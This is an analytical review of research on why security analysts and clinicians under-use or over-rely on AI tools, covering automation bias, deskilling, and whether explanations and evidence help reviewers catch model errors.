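The interviews suggest that one bad model can make analysts trust later ones less. Data scientists built models with little help from the analysts, whose work they did not know well. One analyst called a model "a very far project from us" because the team had learned of it only after it was finished. Another recalled a period when the data scientists' models created a lot of extra work and some gave poor results. A data scientist admitted that one model had been unnecessary and performed badly, and thought the analysts had "lost a lot of confidence in us".

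Analysts then stopped using some models without telling the data scientists who had built them. "I think they are sometimes afraid of telling us," one data scientist said. The department collected feedback at regular meetings, where managers were present and the most experienced analysts did most of the talking. Analysts were more candid in small talk. Without honest criticism, the data scientists could not easily tell which models were failing or why, so the next model was more likely to disappoint too.

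This sequence combines remarks from several people, who may have had different models in mind. No interviewee described all of it, and the study includes no logs of who used what. It still shows how justified mistrust can become unjustified. The analysts had good reason to doubt a team that had sent them a bad model, but if the team's next model is better, analysts who do not try it will not find out. The data scientist who spoke of lost confidence understood this, and said that anything they sent now had to be "really good".

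Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend appointing someone to collect analysts' criticisms and present them at meetings. Usage logs would show more directly whether analysts use the AI, but they can mislead. The breast specialists Lebovitz studied routinely opened the AI results and then ignored them, so a log of clicks would have recorded them as users. Analysts might do the same if they thought managers were checking the logs.

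### Job fears and lack of time

Most interviewees at the bank were worried about the future of the analyst's profession. One analyst expected that AI would replace "some of us". Another said that colleagues were scared of losing their jobs and that this was "the main reason why they don't want this technology", though this is one person's account of other people's motives. The leaders were not yet very concerned, because only a few models were running.

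The fear of losing jobs to automation has some basis. In an early 2025 survey of 1,000 cybersecurity professionals, commissioned by the security software company Exabeam, 37% reported workforce reductions tied to automation. The number of radiologists, however, is still growing steadily, according to Knowable Magazine, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace them within five years.

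The bank's analysts also wanted relief from scrolling through endless events, and one was grateful to the company for trying to remove that work. An analyst can believe a model is accurate and enjoy the lighter workload but still have a reason not to help improve it, and a more accurate model would make this problem worse.

*Nurses' AI training acceptance and tool usage* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 591 nurses at three hospitals in western China in February 2026. Nurses who did not use AI were more anxious about it, including about losing their jobs. But the link between anxiety and use was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the nurses' hospital, age, experience and attitudes. All the nurses surveyed at one hospital used AI tools, compared with half at another (115 of 229) and none at the third. Differences that large suggest that access matters more than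 feelings, which gives some reason to doubt that anxiety is the main cause of non-use elsewhere. Negative attitudes were still associated with lower use, although the direction of that result is uncertain because the paper does not explain clearly how it scored attitudes.

Half of the bank's interviewees named lack of time as one of the biggest difficulties in working together on AI. Data scientists struggled to arrange meetings with some analysts, who worked evening and night shifts. One analyst said there was little time for an AI project "even though we really wanted to do it", so it would be wrong to call this resistance. Time also affects trust, because analysts need to compare a model's verdicts with the facts for a while before they know when to believe it.

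### What nurses and doctors object to

Managers sometimes explain non-use by the age of their staff. In *Perspectives and Experiences of Nurse Managers on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, managers described resistance to change, particularly among older nurses. But the doubts that one manager attributed to experienced nurses were practical and reasonable: whether the system would add to their workload, make mistakes or expose patients' data. An interviewee at the bank also thought older teams were more resistant, but Guo and colleagues found that older and more experienced nurses were more likely to use AI.

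*Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, a review of interview studies and similar research, sorts nurses' objections into three groups. The first concerns the product, including invented information, leaks of patient data and technical failures. The second concerns the profession, including the loss of humane care and of nurses' freedom to decide. The third concerns who would be responsible for a mistake. Better software could fix most of the problems in the first group, but only an employer, regulator or court can settle who is responsible.

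People who have used a particular product make more specific complaints. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool that detects bleeding in the skull. Only 20% agreed that it improved the quality of care, and 29% recommended keeping it. About 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 32% worried about the legal consequences of overriding it. Radiologists who worry about this might follow the tool without trusting it. Only 20% wanted more training or feedback on how to use it, so most did not think their own lack of skill was the problem.

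*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025 and found that, of the factors measured, alert fatigue had the strongest association with the intention to override. The study classed 32.2% of the nurses as resistant to AI alerts. This group felt least able to speak up safely in their teams, which recalls the bank's silent analysts. Because the survey took place at a single point in time and recorded only intentions, it cannot show that fatigue came first or that the nurses did what they said they would. It also classed 26.8% of nurses as over-trusting based only on their answers, without comparing their trust with the accuracy of the alerts.

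Some objections to AI tools would remain even if the tools were excellent. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* reports that clinicians resist even accurate tools that seem to encroach on their judgement. Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* mentioned a fear of being replaced, and thought physicians might distrust a system that measured the quality of their diagnoses. Making such a system more accurate might make it less welcome, because it would measure that quality better.

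### What executives and analysts report

Managers who hear little criticism of a tool may think it is working well. In Exabeam's survey, 71% of executives said AI had significantly improved their security teams' productivity, but 22% of analysts agreed. According to Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously*, 38% of executives would let AI act independently in cyber defence, while 10% of analysts trusted it to act on its own.

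A 49-point gap is hard to dismiss, but it has several possible explanations. Executives may count hours saved across a department, while analysts notice the hours they spend correcting errors. The survey left "AI" undefined, so an executive thinking of a new chatbot and an analyst thinking of an old anomaly detector could both be right. Exabeam does not say in its announcement whether the two groups worked for the same companies. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes AI agents and presents them in the announcement as a way to close the gap.

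*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78%, and the share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. In 2026, about two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times.

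More teams were using AI, and for harder work, so they had more opportunities to see it fail even if the tools had not become worse. Asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 49% of practitioners chose classifying threats and 30% chose confirming that a threat was real. Bromiley concludes that "the workforce is not resisting AI". Among the two-thirds who said AI had affected their job satisfaction, 70% felt a greater sense of accomplishment from making it work, although 48% had mixed feelings about depending on it.

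The survey is a poor guide to people who reject AI altogether, because every respondent's organisation was using it or planning to. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts. Bromiley works for the AI vendor Prophet Security, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft. These commercial interests make the high rate of reported failures more credible and the claim that workers are not resisting somewhat less credible.

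### Resistance or good judgement

Ram and Sheth developed innovation resistance theory to explain why people reject new products. They were responding to researchers who assumed every innovation was good and asked only what would speed its adoption. The theory includes three functional barriers: a product is hard to use or fits badly with existing work (usage), offers too little benefit (value) or might cause harm (risk). The two psychological barriers are attachment to established ways (tradition) and a threat to how people see themselves or are seen by others (image).

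Slavova and Zhauniarovich use the theory to interpret the bank case, and they class job fears under tradition and image. Fear of losing a salary could equally count as a risk, since the theory's risk category includes financial consequences. This flexibility is a weakness, because the theory can describe almost any non-use without showing whether the user was right. It has one category for a breast specialist who finds the marks useless and another for an analyst who dislikes change.

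Their paper attributes the low use at the bank mainly to human resistance and structural inefficiencies "rather than technical limitations". The study cannot support this claim, because the researchers did not measure how well the models worked, and people on both sides described models that had worked badly. *Cognitive alignment in cardiovascular AI* argues instead that clinicians who opt out are making "a plea for better design".

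Specific problems with AI tools explain more of the evidence on non-use than a general dislike of AI does. Users mostly complain about false alarms, extra work and output that nobody can check. In one hospital, members of the same profession used one tool and ignored two others. Security teams keep adopting AI while criticising it, which would be odd if they simply disliked it. But people with a good reason to ignore a tool can still make a bad decision by ignoring it. For example, a radiologist who dismisses a tool's marks in seconds may rarely learn which of them were cancers. Some people also avoid AI because they fear for their jobs, and better design would not remove that fear.

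Telling the explanations apart requires data on cases where the user and the tool disagree. Suppose a model calls 200 alerts malicious that an analyst would dismiss, and a later investigation confirms 20 of them as attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, ignoring the model was a serious mistake, because about 17 hours of work would have caught 20 attacks. Yet the mistrust looks justified if judged only by the analyst's accuracy, since the analyst was right nine times out of ten. Few SOCs could do this calculation, since only 25% of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey said their organisation tracked the share of real threats its AI caught.

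The bank could then test these motives by giving some teams a better model, others protected time to learn the existing one, others a written guarantee about their jobs, and others all three, and comparing how often each group acted on the output. If use rose only with the better model, analysts had probably been rejecting a poor tool. If it rose only with the guarantee, fear for their jobs had probably discouraged them. If it stayed low even among teams given all three, habit or professional pride would be a more likely explanation.

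Researchers could also show analysts identical advice and say it came from either a colleague or a model. If analysts accepted the model's advice less often, that would suggest a bias against AI but not prove one, because an analyst can ask a colleague to explain.

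## Over-reliance on wrong output

People who over-rely on a tool repeat its mistakes. One cause is automation bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) defines this bias to include disregarding information that contradicts the tool's advice. People who would normally check a tool's output can also over-rely on it when they are tired or have a long queue of cases.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a physician gives antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. An analyst might never look at a compromised server, for example, because the alert-ranking tool put the server's alert at the bottom of the list. Errors of omission are harder to detect afterwards. For example, a hospital will not find them if it reviews only the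 alerts its staff acted on.

### Deference to a tool that is usually right

Following a tool's wrong output is over-reliance only if the user had evidence that the tool was wrong, or could easily have obtained it, and did not use it. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, its user would be right in 80 without it, and nothing about a case indicates which of them to believe. A user who always defers to the tool will make five mistakes instead of 20. A reviewer who looked only at those five might blame automation bias, even though deferring was the best policy.

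*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a case where clinicians were usually right to defer to AI. They diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, 31.7% were correct.

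In the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so at most 13 of the changes could have come from over-reliance on wrong advice.

Agreement with a wrong AI is not always over-reliance, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched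 it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the AI, and even that difference might be due to chance.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. But the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a clinic. The paper's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

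### Mammograms with wrong and missing marks

Researchers had documented both kinds of error in mammography before they tested chatbots. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

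Another experiment measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong.

These experiments show that specialists can make both errors, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

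Doctors also follow bad advice from people. *Do as AI say* gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount whichever source was named. The experiment used only eight cases, and most of the physicians were fairly inexperienced. If the result holds more widely, "automation bias" is partly a general difficulty in judging advice when the answer is uncertain.

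### A trial of physicians trained in AI

Training is an obvious remedy for over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run by Qazi and colleagues between June and August 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

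Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify? (2025)*, answers earn points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

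These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half the cases in the second group had no planted errors. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on those cases, their top diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with errors. Planted errors would then have led to almost three fewer correct diagnoses per ten cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

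The most serious objections to the trial concern its realism. It used written cases, whereas a physician in a hospital could re-examine the patient or order a test that might expose the mistake. The trial also put errors in half the cases, far more than a good current model would make. Doctors who rarely see errors might be less watchful, so the trial could understate how often they miss one.

The sample was small, with 22 physicians in each group instead of the 25 planned. But even the lower end of the confidence interval is a drop of eight points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether doctors elsewhere would respond the same way.

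GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters less because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians would not necessarily be better at noticing those that remained, and the model might explain them more convincingly.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Sánchez points out that it cannot show whether the course helped either, because every participant was trained. It does show that these physicians adopted some of the errors even though they had been taught to evaluate AI output and were free to ignore it.

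*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with the model's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have helped physicians decide when to be careful, but they were also a second opinion on each case, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean the physicians became less biased. Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial cannot show how much harm the errors did.

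Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish between notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes from doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few errors that doctors had adopted from the chatbot.

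### Physicians who saw the outcomes

The physicians in the trials above did not find out whether their diagnoses were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether feedback would help physicians notice that an AI was faulty. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

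| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

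In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, but physicians rated it as more effective for patients labeled "high sensitivity". In the second, the drug did nothing, yet physicians still thought it worked and gave the two groups different ratings.

The physicians' choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 19 of those 30 patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. This difference made the label appear to predict recovery. But a physician who compared only treated patients would have seen about the same recovery rate in both groups. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, and so had little evidence that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

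Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. These reasons could justify their early treatment decisions, but they are a weaker defence of the ratings the physicians gave after 60 outcomes, because those ratings were supposed to describe how well the drug had worked.

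No group in the experiments received the same labels from a source other than AI, so the results do not show that labels from AI are especially persuasive. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes towards AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not predict how they used the drug. This fits the evidence on non-use, in which radiologists with similar attitudes to AI used one tool and ignored two others.

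A hospital cannot assume that doctors will discover that a model is faulty just by using it. It needs to compare outcomes for patients who had the same treatment but different labels, and it needs enough untreated patients to judge whether the treatment works at all.

### Loss of skill

Over-reliance could also make people worse at working without the tool, and so less able to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

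Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. However, the study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI. Sánchez notes that seasonal changes, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain the fall in detection. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. It also reports that, among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. This rise gives some reason to doubt that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

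A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
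| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned from the tool.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected a loss of skill at finding small adenomas. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after AI. Loss of skill remains a plausible risk, but neither study is strong enough to show how large any loss is or how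 long it lasts.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Security practitioners have similar fears. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 people who worked in the security operations centres of 17 organisations and had used language models. Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented information. As they delegated more to models, their main worry shifted from false alarms, which waste analysts' time, to attacks that a model wrongly dismisses, which may continue unnoticed.

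A SOC manager said people might find that a model works well, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, convincing explanations of wrong answers and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. One analyst worried about losing skills and compared it to forgetting how to read a paper map.

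Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives, with people making the final check. This would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also give analysts more alerts to check. Participants attributed over-reliance partly to time pressure and exhaustion, so the extra alerts could weaken the human check that this approach depends on. Some participants also thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although junior analysts are often expected to benefit most from using it.

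Practitioners described their fears in the interviews, and many of their examples were predictions. The researchers also gave participants a list of risks that included over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent.

Records of actual use suggest a more limited role for language models. Singh and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Thurner and colleagues, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC sent to a model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting information and gathering context, and rarely asked for high-stakes decisions. About 31% of the queries were about understanding commands.

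This is some evidence that the analysts made the decisions themselves, but a model's interpretation can still determine a decision. If a model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst may close the alert without asking the model whether to close it. A count of query types doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong or what analysts did with them.

Neither study planted errors and measured how many the analysts caught, as Qazi and colleagues did with physicians. Thurner and colleagues suggest such an experiment for future work, comparing junior and senior analysts who sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The experiment should include real attacks that the model dismisses as well as harmless events that it flags, because practitioners mainly fear errors of omission. Without good experiments of this kind, the size of the effect in SOCs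 is largely a guess.

### What happens as models improve

A simple formula shows how a better model and a less careful reviewer might combine:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *o* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The first part of the formula gives the AI errors that remain uncorrected, and the second gives the errors that the reviewer adds. The values below are invented for illustration.

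| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 50% | 20% |
| Share of correct outputs overridden (*o*) | 2% | 2% |
| AI errors that get through | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Final error rate | 6.8% | 3.6% |

The final error rate falls by almost half, even though the reviewer becomes more complacent and catches a much smaller share of the AI's errors. If the reviewer caught none of them, the rate would still be only about 4%. Complacency alone is therefore not a good reason to keep the weaker model in this example.

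However, review cuts the weaker model's error rate from 10% to 6.8% but raises the better model's from 2% to 3.6%, because the reviewer of the better model spoils more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones. If that reviewer kept overriding correct outputs at the same rate, they would have to catch 98% of the AI's errors to break even. If they still caught only 20% of errors, they would have to override no more than about 0.4% of correct outputs.

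Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, which cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, while physicians who could use it scored 76%. Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in AI companies, and most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, but the findings still give serious reason to doubt that a human check always makes AI safer.

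The formula does not show that hospitals or SOCs should remove the reviewer, because it treats all errors as equally harmful. Catching one missed stroke may be worth many unnecessary scans. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's skill does not depend on which errors the model makes. A better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving the ones people find hardest to spot. Attackers will also look for cases the model gets wrong.

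An overall error rate is especially misleading when dangerous cases are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a tool that dismisses every alert has an error rate of only 0.1%. A SOC should therefore apply the formula separately to real attacks and harmless events. If a tool dismisses 40% of real attacks, and analysts catch 20% of those mistakes but wrongly dismiss 2% of the attacks it flags, the SOC will miss about a third of all attacks.

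Managers can estimate *c* and *o* by adding cases with known answers to the normal queue, as long as a safeguard prevents any action on a real patient or network. Some of these should be dangerous cases that the tool cleared, because a test containing only alerts would not measure errors of omission. Managers could then concentrate human review on the kinds of cases where review corrects more harm than it causes.

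## Explanations and evidence that users can check

Designers have tried to make a tool's mistakes easier for reviewers to catch by explaining how the model reached its output or by giving evidence for what the output claims. If a tool flags a login as malicious, for example, the explanation might be that the late hour and foreign address raised the score most, while the evidence might be the login record and the address's entry on a list of known attackers.

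A tool's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is separate from its explanations and evidence. A model can be accurate without explaining anything, and an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Genuine evidence can also fail to support the conclusion, for instance if a login attempt came from a hostile address but failed.

*To explain or not to explain?* reports an argument that clinicians need validated accuracy more than they need to understand how a system produced its output. That is reasonable when a hospital is choosing a tool, but a doctor cannot use average accuracy to identify which outputs are wrong. Identifying them depends on verifiability, which is how easily a user can confirm an output without redoing the work. The radiologists whose tool estimated children's bone ages had almost no way to do this, because their only check was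 to read the same X-ray again.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that explanations can increase over-reliance. Explanations reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

### What security staff ask for and what they open

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a verdict, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the flagged object's history. For each kind, 14 to 16 practitioners thought it would help. Ten wanted explanations to judge whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. Some feared that explanations would only create more work, or that a wrong one would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

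People use explanations less than such answers suggest. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added an explanation tool to the software used by an 11-person incident response team. The tool ranked the ten features that most influenced how a classifier labelled a suspicious file. Over a 79-day period spanning the launch, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older version of the explanations for two of the nine alerts promoted before the launch, and the new version for two of the eight promoted afterward.

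The researchers concluded that the tool did not improve analysts' accuracy, but they had little chance of detecting an improvement. Explanations were read in only four cases, and the logs recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether it was right. The study is more informative about why the explanations were so little used. They sat behind a collapsed menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. The classifier was also only one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and analysts could decide faster by examining the file directly than by working out why one detector had flagged it. The staff who maintained the model had more use for explanations, because their job included finding its wrong predictions.

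A larger study, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Since a language model can write an explanation that seems well supported for a wrong verdict, such explanations could make analysts' trust match the model's accuracy less closely.

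### Explanations of wrong advice

An explanation protects users only if it helps them reject bad output. Some experiments cannot test whether it does. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and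 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), although the interval does not rule out a useful benefit from heatmaps.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one bias in which the model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to recognise what it was highlighting, know that low bone density had no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the model was unsound. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but it does not help much in deciding whether the patient has pneumonia.

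Heatmaps may add little to doctors' accuracy even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias.

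Language models can give explanations in words, which doctors may find easier to judge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two kinds of output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, brought smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

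Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their results support this only in part. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with little or no explanation, and 80.0% with the ranked list. The reasoning therefore seems to have been safer than the list but no safer than little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format's advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but not in one limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

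*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation in security. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
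| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

In a small study by Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, written reasoning was the quickest kind of explanation to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Participants did better when the explanation showed what would change an alert's priority, for example that it would drop if the address were not on a list of known threats. Analysts can then check that fact, though these explanations took more time and effort to use. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any style was better than none. Rajhans describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

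### A companion built inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of evidence. Two doctoral students worked for 14 months as Tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large American university, where most of their colleagues were also students. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system to another. To find out who was behind an alert, an analyst might look up an outside address, search the logs for the computer that had contacted it, and then find that computer's owner.

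The researchers built an investigation agent, which they called a companion, to do these searches and draft the report that closes a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model running on a machine inside the SOC, so no sensitive data left the university. The companion could read data in other systems but not change it. Analysts could ask it questions, edit its standing instructions and watch each step of its reasoning.

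For the last four months, managers let experienced analysts use the companion if they wished. In the first four weeks, they used it for only three tickets. Its drafts correctly described the results of each search in text, but analysts would not rely on the descriptions, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots from the original sources to their own reports.

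On 28 May 2026, the researchers changed the companion so that it opened the page behind each search, captured a screenshot and attached it to the draft. Analysts used it on another 105 tickets by the end of July. Six analysts used it in all, but three of them accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets.

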